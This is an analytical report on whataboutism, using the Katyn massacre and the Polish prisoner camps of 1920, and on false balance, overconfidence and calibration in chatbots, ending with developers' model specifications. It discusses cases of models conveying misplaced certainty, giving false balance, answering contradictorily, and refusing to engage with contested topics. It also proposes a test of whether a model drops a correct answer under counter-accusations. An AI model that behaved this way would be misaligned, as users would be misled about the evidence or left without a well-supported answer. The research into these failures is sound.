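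The word is now more closely associated with the Cold War. In *Come again, Comrade?*, an article for The Economist, Lucas (2008) writes that the Soviet Union trained its propagandists in the tactic. They would answer Western criticism of the invasion of Afghanistan by bringing up apartheid in South Africa, and complaints about imprisoned dissidents by bringing up jailed trade unionists. Lucas concedes that it is "not a bad tactic", because criticism needs context, but thinks people can overdo it. Many of the Soviet replies were also true, including a favourite one, that Americans had lynched Black people.

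### Katyn and the Polish camps

A dispute between Russia and Poland shows what a true reply can and can't do. The charge is that the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940. The reply is that thousands of Soviet prisoners had died in Polish camps twenty years earlier.

The evidence for the accusation is unusually good. The European Court of Human Rights' *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013) summarises facts that the parties, including the Russian government, submitted or did not dispute. The Soviet Union captured the prisoners after it invaded eastern Poland in September 1939. On 5 March 1940 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, ordered the NKVD to shoot them without summoning them or telling them the charges. Stalin and five colleagues signed the decision.

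In a secret 1959 note, the head of the KGB, the NKVD's successor, reported that the NKVD had shot 21,857 people: 4,421 in the Katyn forest near Smolensk, 3,820 from the Starobelsk camp, 6,311 from the Ostashkov camp, and 7,305 in other camps and prisons. He proposed destroying the victims' files, partly because a leak would contradict the official story that the Germans had killed them. The Soviet Union kept to that story until April 1990, when President Mikhail Gorbachev gave Poland documents about the massacre.

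The reply took its modern form later that year. Karpus, Korkuć and Rezmer (2025), in *Prisoners of War 1920*, cite an order of 3 November 1990 in which Gorbachev told officials to find an event in Soviet-Polish history in which the Soviet side had suffered losses, for possible use in talks with Poland. Their publisher is Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, a state body with a side in the dispute, but the order is a Soviet document that Russia handed over in 1992.

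The complaint was not new. In *The Soviet-Polish Peace of 1921 and the Creation of Interwar Europe*, Borzęcki (2008) describes Soviet delegates complaining in December 1920 that Poland treated Communist prisoners especially badly.

Historians agree that many Soviet prisoners died in Polish captivity between 1919 and 1921, but disagree on how many. Polish and Russian historians jointly published the surviving documents in 2004. The Polish editors, Zbigniew Karpus and Waldemar Rezmer, estimated 16,000 to 17,000 deaths, while the Russian historian Gennady Matveyev estimated 18,000 to 20,000. Polskie Radio's *Russia’s ‘anti-Katyń’ narrative distorts fate of Soviet POWs in 1920 war* (2026) mentions estimates as low as 14,000. The Institute of National Remembrance's *People war and mathematics* attributes a higher estimate of 25,000 to 28,000 to Matveyev.

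| Estimate | Prisoners | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and Rezmer | about 110,000 | 16,000–17,000 | about 15% |
| Matveyev, lower figure | at least 157,000 | 18,000–20,000 | 11–13% |
| Matveyev, higher figure | about 207,000 | 25,000–28,000 | 12–14% |

The two sides' historians disagree less about the death rate than about the number of deaths, because Matveyev also counts more prisoners.

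In 2014 Russia's culture minister, Vladimir Medinsky, said 100,000 Red Army prisoners had died in Polish camps. According to the Institute, he took the highest estimates of how many soldiers Poland had captured, subtracted the 67,000 who went home, and counted the rest as dead. But the rest included about 25,000 men who had joined anti-Bolshevik units, as well as prisoners who escaped or stayed in Poland. Even *Red Army prisoners in Polish camps*, published by the partisan Russian site Military Review, gives 18,000 to 20,000 as the most likely toll.

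Most of the deaths were from typhus, cholera, dysentery or other diseases. Conditions in the camps were poor, and got worse in autumn 1920, when Polish victories brought in many more prisoners. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Soviet prisoners of war interned in Poland in the years 1919 1921* notes that the camps had infirmaries and that Poland closed the one at Brest after an epidemic, which also killed its head doctor. The Institute blames the poverty and disorganisation of a state ravaged by war. Another historian might judge the Polish authorities more harshly, but nobody has produced a Polish equivalent of the Politburo's order.

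Someone who answers a question about Katyn with "what about the Polish camps?" might be denying the charge, questioning the accuser, adding context or changing the subject. The words can be the same in all four cases, but each use has a different bearing on whether the charge is true.

### Denying the charge

A comparison can support a denial by pointing to another suspect. After the German army found the graves at Katyn in 1943, the Soviet government said German troops had captured the prisoners and shot them in 1941. Soviet prosecutors brought the charge against Nazi leaders at Nuremberg in 1946, though the tribunal's judgment did not mention Katyn.

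"What about the Germans?" was therefore a relevant question, because it bore directly on who committed the crime. German forces did murder enormous numbers of prisoners in the occupied Soviet Union, so it was reasonable to suspect them until better evidence came out. The Politburo's order and the KGB's count now show that the Soviets committed it.

"What about the Polish camps?" does not support a denial in this way. In the model of Ruth and Carl, evidence changes belief only if it is more or less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Epidemics in Polish camps in 1920 were no more likely if the Germans shot the officers two decades later than if the NKVD did. If anything, resentment over those deaths would have given Soviet leaders a motive, which slightly strengthens the charge against them.

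Some denials are vaguer. *The Katyń Massacres before the European Court of Human Rights* reports that Russian military prosecutors and courts held that the prisoners "had disappeared" in the spring of 1940, or that if anyone did execute them, there might have been just cause. An arbiter can check such a statement against the documents, like any other factual claim.

### Questioning the accuser

Philosophers call the reply "you do it too" a *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives the example of a father who smokes and tells his son that smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The son objects that his father smokes. The father may be a hypocrite, but smoking is still unhealthy. Aikin adds that the father's failure to quit supports his point about addiction.

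Hypocrisy can still matter indirectly. If we are relying on someone's word, signs that they don't believe it are a reason to trust it less. They may also have been selective with their evidence, even if their argument looks sound. Aikin argues that a charge of hypocrisy is damaging only if the two cases are similar and the conduct is habitual and close in time to the criticism. A child who complains that his father stays up later has missed a relevant difference, since adults need less sleep. An atheist who served at the altar as a boy isn't a hypocrite, because he has had time to change his mind.

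The comparison with the Polish camps fits these conditions poorly. Poland's government in 1990 was not the one that ran the camps, about seventy years had passed, and the deaths in the camps came from an epidemic rather than a mass shooting. More importantly, nobody has to take Poland's word for what happened at Katyn, because even a reader who thinks the Polish government is entirely hypocritical can read the order that Stalin signed.

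In 1943 the charge came from a far worse accuser. Nazi Germany was carrying out the Holocaust when it publicised the graves, and it had an obvious interest in dividing the Allies. The charge was true, although it was reasonable to doubt it while the main evidence came from German-controlled territory.

A charge of inconsistency can also be about how someone applies a rule, rather than about their character. Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, analyses replies in which one person accuses another of applying a general principle selectively. Suppose a Polish official argues that every state must account for the prisoners who died in its custody. A Russian can fairly answer that the same rule applies to Poland's camps. If both accept the rule, Poland must account for the deaths in its camps, and Russia must still account for the shootings.

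Whether unfairness is relevant depends on what people are arguing about. In one of Bowell's examples, a boy refuses to tidy his room because his father hasn't told his brother to tidy an equally messy one. In another, a manager asks an employee to work at the weekend but excuses a colleague who has a hockey match. The boy may have a fair complaint about his father, but his room is still a mess. The employee has a better case for refusing, because the dispute is about who should have to work. Likewise, a double standard can be a good reason to object to who gets punished, but it isn't a reason to doubt what they did.

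### Adding context

Some claims can't be judged without comparisons. "Soviet prisoners died in Polish camps" is true whatever happened elsewhere, but "Poland ran death camps" also implies that the deaths were intended. To judge that, it helps to ask, "What about Polish prisoners held by the Soviets in the same war?"

According to Polskie Radio, Soviet forces captured 44,000 Poles, of whom 5,000 to 7,000 remain unaccounted for after subtracting those who returned home or stayed in Russia. That is 11% to 16%, close to the share of Soviet prisoners who died in Polish captivity, though the comparison is rough because some of the missing men may have survived. Disease killed more than 200,000 Red Army soldiers in 1920, compared with about 120,000 who died in battle. Such base rates suggest that 12% to 15% of prisoners could have died without a plan to kill them, although this doesn't excuse avoidable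 neglect.

Katyn looks very different on the same measure. The Politburo's order covered about 14,700 men in the three special prisoner-of-war camps, and the KGB counted 14,552 dead from those camps. Nearly all of them were shot within weeks, on written orders.

The deaths in Polish camps show that Soviet families also lost thousands of men in the other country's custody, which refutes the claim that only Poles suffered. The deaths would be comparable to Katyn in intent if historians found an order to kill the prisoners, or proof that officials withheld available food and medicine so that the prisoners would die. Without such evidence, the camps could still be a case of serious neglect, which is a different wrong from execution. Even if the inflated figure of 100,000 were true, it would not show whether anyone intended the deaths or change who shot the Polish prisoners.

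Casey and Aikin (*What About Whataboutism?*, 2024) argue that the typical whataboutist accepts the original charge and asks whether the speaker has considered all the relevant cases. On their account, the reply is fair if the new cases are relevant and improve the discussion. Bowell gives the example of Jay Marlowe, who asked why New Zealand had welcomed Ukrainians but not other people fleeing violence. His comparison depended on the Ukrainians' need being real, and he wanted the country to extend the same principle to the others by doing more for them.

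### Changing the subject

A comparison becomes a distraction when it replaces an answer. If someone asks who shot the prisoners at Katyn, and the reply is only that Poland had terrible camps in 1920, the question has not been answered. Bowell classes such replies as red herrings, arguments that draw attention away from the point at issue. She notes that a red herring can be related to the subject, and even important. British violence was relevant to the history of the Troubles, but mentioning it did not answer a condemnation of a particular IRA attack.

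One way to spot a diversion is to suppose the new accusation is entirely true and ask whether that would change the answer to the original question. If it wouldn't, the accusation may still be worth discussing separately.

Objections can also persuade by their number rather than their relevance. Casey and Aikin imagine a couple discussing whether to buy a dishwasher. One partner asks about the cost and the heat, which are sensible concerns, and then about the noise, the water, the electricity and the residue on glasses. The number of questions makes the case for buying the dishwasher look weak, even if none of them matters much. A person defending a government can do the same by listing other countries' crimes, each of which takes longer to discuss than to mention.

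Casey and Aikin also criticise the assumption, behind many such lists, that condemning one wrong means ranking it above all others. Even someone who wants a ranking has to examine each wrong separately first.

People who face a "what about…?" objection can also misuse the term "whataboutism." Gorbachev's order suggests that his government went looking for a grievance because it needed one, but thousands of Soviet prisoners had died. Dismissing their deaths as "whataboutism" because of who raised them would be the same mistake the smoker's son would make if he concluded that smoking was safe.

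### What such replies do to public opinion

Chow and Levin tested the tactic in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (International Organization, 2024). In August and September 2021, they gave 2,452 US adults two fictional news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a foreign government held refugees in violent, overcrowded centres and planned to deport them. The United States criticised the country and threatened to punish it. The researchers randomly varied whether that country was Russia, Turkey or Germany.

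They also varied the country's response. Its spokesperson declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or accused the United States of a double standard. The accusations were of three kinds:

- a recent, similar wrong, such as US interference in at least 23 elections since 2000;
- an older, similar wrong, such as interference in at least 23 elections between 1946 and 1959;
- an unrelated wrong, the torture of terrorism suspects at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere.

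The table shows how many percentage points each accusation took off public support, compared with no comment.

| Accusation | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | −18 | −10 |
| Older but similar | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated | −7 | No significant change |

These reactions roughly match Aikin's conditions, since similar and recent wrongs reduced approval the most. But participants didn't dismiss irrelevant comparisons completely. Torture at Guantanamo has no bearing on whether another country interfered in a French election, yet mentioning it still reduced approval of the US response.

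The speaker's identity made little difference, although Chow and Levin had expected the reply to work better coming from a friendly country. Approval fell by 21 points when the reply came from Russia and by 22 when it came from Germany. The effect was less consistent for Turkey, perhaps because participants already knew of its role in the Syrian refugee crisis.

This result can be true alongside the evidence that people discount sources they see as hostile. The stories said that experienced, independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation, so participants didn't need to trust Russia to believe it. They were in Carl's position after he had looked up the vote totals. The experiment doesn't show that a distrusted speaker would be as effective with an unverified accusation, or with a false one such as the claim of 100,000 deaths.

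In January 2022, Chow and Levin repeated the main comparison with 3,200 US adults and added US government replies to the accusation. Dismissing the accusation as a distraction didn't significantly help in either story. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing improvements reduced the damage to approval by 11 points, and pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees reduced it by 8. Both replies also limited the loss of support for sanctions. In the election story, neither admitting fault nor saying the United States had intervened to promote democracy made a significant difference.

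Candour may therefore work better than dismissal, but only on some subjects. The refugee replies also gave participants new facts, whereas the election replies mostly relied on participants trusting America's motives or its promise to behave better. That difference may explain the results, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

Chow and Levin's results show that whataboutism can protect a government from consequences. They measured approval of US criticism and support for punishment, but did not test whether participants stopped believing the original charge. A person could reasonably think both that Russia had interfered in the election and that the United States was in no position to punish it. The largest measured reason for the fall in approval was doubt about America's sincerity, which accounted for almost a third of it. Belief that the two countries were morally equivalent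 accounted for only about 5%.

No published study seems to have tested how language models respond to whataboutist replies. Ortu and colleagues found that models sometimes presented a distorted account of history as equal to the mainstream one, but their study did not include counter-accusations after correct answers. Researchers could ask a model who shot the prisoners at Katyn, then reply with the documented deaths in Polish camps, the false figure of 100,000 deaths there, or the claim that the Germans shot the prisoners. They could then check separately whether the model changed its answer about the shootings, accepted the false number, or refused to acknowledge the true one.

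## How do false balance and overconfidence mislead people?

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. For example, a chatbot could answer a question about the Katyn massacre with one paragraph on the Politburo's order to shoot the prisoners and an equally long one on the Soviet claim that the Germans did it. Each paragraph might accurately report what one side said, but readers would get the wrong idea of the evidence. A chatbot can also be overconfident and express more certainty than the evidence allows.

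False balance was a problem in newspapers long before chatbots existed. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) analysed 636 articles about global warming from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that covered whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which came closest to the scientific consensus.

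The study also counted balanced coverage of what to do about warming as biased. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that journalists had misdescribed the science but objects that the study confused scientific findings with policy choices. The objection is fair because how quickly to cut emissions depends partly on values, so giving both sides of that question equal space isn't necessarily false balance. The 53% figure concerns only the factual question.

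### One comment from each side

Counting articles doesn't show what readers concluded from them. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) ran a demanding test of this by telling all his participants exactly how many experts took each view.

His first three studies used film reviews. US participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided about the other five, the mediocre ones. Some participants also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. Their estimates differed less between the good and mediocre films than those of participants who saw only the counts (*d* = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in the three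 studies). The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it. In every study, the excerpts narrowed the average gap between estimates for good and mediocre films by a small amount, less than 5 points out of 100.

The fourth study's topic is closer to a political dispute. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the share of a panel of leading US economists who agreed with it.

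| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

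Participants then judged how much the economists agreed. One question asked for the chance that two randomly chosen panel members would share the same opinion, which participants could calculate from the percentages. The correct answer is about 87% for the carbon tax and 35% for the minimum wage.

Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. They saw less agreement among economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares than participants who read only the percentages, and they were less likely to think economists agreed enough on these issues to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the two issues that divided economists. The order of the percentages and comments made no significant difference to perceived agreement.

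Koehler asked readers how many economists agreed, and the comments contained no information about that, though a lone dissenter's good argument might reasonably change a reader's own mind. He suggests that people don't take into account that someone picked the dissenter to represent a small minority, or that one comment on each side makes opinion look evenly split. The experiments didn't test which explanation is right.

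A dissent can also be weaker than it looks. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare, then added, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." A format that gives each side one slot presents this qualified objection as full opposition.

When GPT-5.4 gave one paragraph to each side in the study by Stray and colleagues, liberals and conservatives approved of its answers about equally. Those questions were mostly about values. On a question of fact, the same format would resemble the one that misled Koehler's participants, so an AI arbiter could win both sides' approval while misleading them about the evidence.

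### Does stating the weight of evidence help?

Broadcasters have adopted the partial remedy of reporting both views and saying which one the evidence favours. Koehler quotes guidance to this effect from the BBC Trust and NPR's ethics handbook.

Imundo (2021) and her colleague David Rapp tested whether emphasising expert consensus counters false balance in climate change coverage. In three experiments, reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of how much experts agreed, even when the consensus view appeared alongside it and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Some participants then read a statement emphasising the broader consensus, which led them to give less weight to climate change deniers, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. The researchers call such statements a "promising" approach for journalists who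 still want to include fringe voices.

This result is compatible with Koehler's because the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp found that false balance does less damage when it comes with a statement of the consensus. Koehler gave everyone the figures and found that the two comments still did some damage. A chatbot that must mention a fringe view should therefore say how little support the view has, but giving it less space may be the safest way to avoid the distortion.

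Neither remedy is certain to work on committed partisans. Koehler's participants had no reason to doubt the count of economists, and most had no strong feelings about taxi fares. Carl might reply that climate scientists all belong to the other camp, so he would learn little about the climate from how many of them agree. Koehler leaves open how false balance affects people who already hold strong opinions.

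### What users think a model knows

A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it is "80% sure" of are true. Chatbots complicate this because the reader usually sees only sentences and has to infer how confident the model is.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how wrong this inference can be. They used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced. For each answer, they calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible responses. Across the experiments, 301 US participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

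People generally thought the models' answers were more accurate than they were, and they were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their explanations.

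In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. The long ones were typically around 100 words, and the shortest stated only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but were no better at spotting the wrong ones. This is a concern for fact-checking, where chatbots often write several paragraphs. Someone reading a long reply about ballot counts may take its length as a sign that the model has checked carefully.

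The model's wording also strongly affected participants' confidence in its answers, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer than the one they doubted.

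Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These figures are rough, since all three are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

Most chatbot answers don't say how certain the model is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so a model can convey certainty without claiming it. When the researchers had GPT-4o say how sure it was, about 15% of its most strongly worded answers were wrong, on average across five languages. It hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants also took hedges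 less seriously in Japanese, so the extra hedging did little to protect them.

### Does admitting doubt protect people?

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested whether hedging stops people from following wrong AI answers. In September 2023, 404 US adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some answered without an AI, and the rest saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. In two of the AI groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but…"). Everyone could search the internet. The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

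| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

Wrong answers from an AI that expressed no uncertainty cut people's accuracy by almost half compared with having no AI. First-person hedges restored nearly half of the lost accuracy. Impersonal hedges seemed to help less, and their overall effect was not statistically significant.

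Hedging helped in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time, so the result doesn't mean that chatbots should hedge more in general. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether that answer was wrong. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time. The chatbots in the experiments by He and colleagues were wrong much less often than that, so hedging all their verdicts would probably have misled more people than it helped.

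People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the AI again (2.91 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), but impersonal hedges had no such effect. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to make it sound confident.

Other ways of showing doubt can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual parts of the text made people agree with the AI more, but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty about relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

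People can judge an AI's verdict better if they look at the evidence behind it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants consistently used the underlying evidence to judge the AI's verdicts, but used it less often when the AI also gave an explanation in ordinary prose. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. That is sensible as long as the flaws are noticeable, but bad explanations often seem sound.

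### How well calibrated are recent models?

Matching a model's words to its confidence helps only if the confidence is accurate. Researchers often measure that accuracy with the Brier score. For each answer, they take the stated probability that it is correct, subtract 1 if it was correct or 0 if it wasn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

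*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) reported scores for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence would expect to score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newer models, so newer releases aren't always better calibrated.

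Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same line as one of the two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, was just as confident but right only 84% of the time.

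GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on a harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked its Ultra version how likely it was to settle each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10%, for a Brier score of 0.351. It would have scored better, at about 0.09, by giving every conjecture a 10% chance, though it couldn't have known that rate in advance. It still tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it settled.

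None of these tests used politically contested claims, where errors in the training text may favour one side and users may push for a particular answer. Still, they suggest that users shouldn't assume a model's confidence is reliable on a new kind of question. Asking the model again is also a poor way to check its answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking for confidence could produce noticeably different scores, and that a model could confidently repeat the same error each time it answered.

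### The cost of hedging and the cost of certainty

The Brier score also shows why neither caution nor firmness works as a general policy. Suppose the evidence supports a claim with probability *p*, and an answer leaves the reader thinking the probability is *q*. The claim is true with probability *p*, in which case the squared error is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is *q*². The expected loss is therefore

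*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, because it reflects how uncertain the claim really is. The second is the extra loss from conveying the wrong probability. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows quickly as they move apart.

| Probability the evidence supports | Extra loss from conveying 50/50 | Extra loss from conveying certainty |
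|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If the evidence makes a claim 90% likely to be true, a chatbot that presents the question as evenly split makes a squared error sixteen times as large as one that presents the claim as certain. If the claim is 60% likely, the overconfident answer has the larger error, by the same ratio. A chatbot that presented every dispute as evenly split would therefore do badly on who carried out the Katyn massacre, where the evidence is close to conclusive, and one that always sounded certain would do badly on a question where the evidence barely favours one side.

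Here *q* is how sure the reader is after reading the answer, which may differ from the confidence the answer was meant to convey. Length and tone can raise *q*, and suspicion can lower it. The same answer may leave Ruth 90% sure and Carl, who is more suspicious, only 60% sure, so no wording will produce the right *q* in both of them.

The penalty for certainty at *p* = 0.9 is small partly because of the scoring rule used. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, anyone who claims complete certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. That rule suits cases where a reader who has become certain would never reconsider. Even under this rule, conveying 99% at *p* = 0.9 would bring a smaller average penalty than conveying 50/50, so false balance remains a serious error.

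A bigger problem is that many contested claims have no agreed *p*, including the laboratory-leak theory of COVID-19 and the minimum-wage claim that divided Koehler's panel. The share of experts who accept a claim isn't its probability. If 93% of economists agree with a claim about a carbon tax, it could be almost certain, or they could all be relying on the same mistaken study.

The formula also treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. Suppose there is a 60% chance, based on the evidence, that a named election worker destroyed ballots. Conveying certainty could expose an innocent person to threats, which is far worse than the same overconfidence about who invented the radio. Caution can also do harm. If there is a 90% chance that a town's water is contaminated, presenting the matter as an open dispute could lead people to drink it.

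## How should a model answer a contested claim and the reply "what about…?"

A chatbot that avoids both false balance and overconfidence must still choose how to handle politically charged questions. It could give a verdict whenever the evidence supports one, lay out the evidence and let the user decide, or decline to judge the dispute.

### Giving a verdict

People who ask "is this true?" want an answer, and many can't work it out alone. Someone who wonders whether fraud decided an election is unlikely to read dozens of court rulings. In the experiments by He and colleagues, correct verdicts with reasons moved people towards the truth even when the chatbot seemed to be on the opposite political side from them. A chatbot that withholds a well-supported conclusion may also suggest that nobody has reached one.

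The main objection is that a few companies would settle facts for millions of people. When a newspaper makes a mistake, a rival can correct it, but a popular model may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. Suppose three newspapers each judge disputed claims correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. People who switched from following that majority to using one model that was right 95% of the time would be wrong more often, even though the model was more accurate than any single newspaper. Asking several models might not solve this, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same errors.

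The companies also have interests of their own. Anthropic uses *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models. Yuval Shany, in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that the document generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of users'. He still credits the company for publishing it, since secrecy is the norm in much of the digital world. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic should add protection for fundamental rights.

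This worry is a strong reason not to give bare verdicts, but a weaker reason not to give verdicts with evidence, because outsiders can check the evidence and show publicly when an answer is wrong. The other two policies would also leave the company with power, since choosing which evidence to show, or which topics are too political to discuss, influences what millions of people believe. Users may find that influence harder to notice.

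### Leaving the verdict to the user

A user who can follow the evidence doesn't have to trust the company's judgment. This matters most for someone like Carl, who would discount the verdict anyway. Evidence also seems to account for most of the persuasion, since GPT-4 had no detectable effect in *Just the facts* when it could not present any. Many people would also rather make up their own minds. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of Claude's constitution, want AI to help people "see more wisely and truly by their own lights".

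But somebody has to choose the evidence, and that choice can favour one side without readers being told. Readers also have trouble weighing the evidence they see. Reading one comment from each side misled Koehler's participants even though they had the exact percentages. If a chatbot only lists two documents for each side, many readers will probably conclude that the question is open.

People can still think independently when a chatbot gives a verdict, as long as it also gives the evidence. Ruth can read the documents and disagree with the conclusion. If the chatbot leaves out the conclusion, a user with no time to read the documents can't easily reach one alone.

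### Declining to judge

One could argue that a chatbot should decline to rule on contested claims, just as a judge steps aside from a case if the parties have good reason to doubt her impartiality, because a company whose model rules on claims about elections may lose the trust of half its users, even on questions about medicine or tax forms. Silence would also have been better than some of the verdicts chatbots have given. For example, Grok's contradictory replies about the video of the Tel Aviv airport were less informative than "I can't tell" would have been.

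If models followed a general rule of staying silent on contested claims, anyone could stop them from stating a fact by disputing it loudly enough. The Katyn massacre was politically charged for almost fifty years because the Soviet government lied about it, and a chatbot that avoided politically charged claims would have helped protect that lie.

Declining can also mislead people about true claims. In one of the two experiments by He and colleagues, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines. OpenAI (2025) lists "refusal to engage with controversial topics" as one of the ways a model could improperly steer its users.

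A chatbot still has good reason to withhold a verdict when the evidence is too weak to support one or the question is about values. If the evidence is weak, it should give a factual answer by saying what is known and what is missing, rather than refuse. If the question is about values, it can set out the considerations without ranking them. But disagreement between two parties doesn't by itself show that the evidence is weak or that the question is about values.

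### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells them to rely on evidence for factual questions and generally to take no stance on moral ones, with exceptions such as slavery and genocide. The models should give views attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". Where no valid opposing view exists, they should avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications".

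On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity remains a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

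Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them philosophically and practically similar despite the reorganisation. He quotes a new passage warning that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. This means a model should not change its verdict on a contested fact because of a guess about the user's politics.

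In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to maintain "factual accuracy and comprehensiveness" on politically sensitive topics and to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. They also ask it to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and to use neutral rather than loaded terms where possible.

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets rules only for models that federal agencies buy. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the order's two standards are "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, models should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user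 asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these standards into contracts.

All three documents therefore ask for accuracy and some form of neutrality. They leave several conflicts unresolved.

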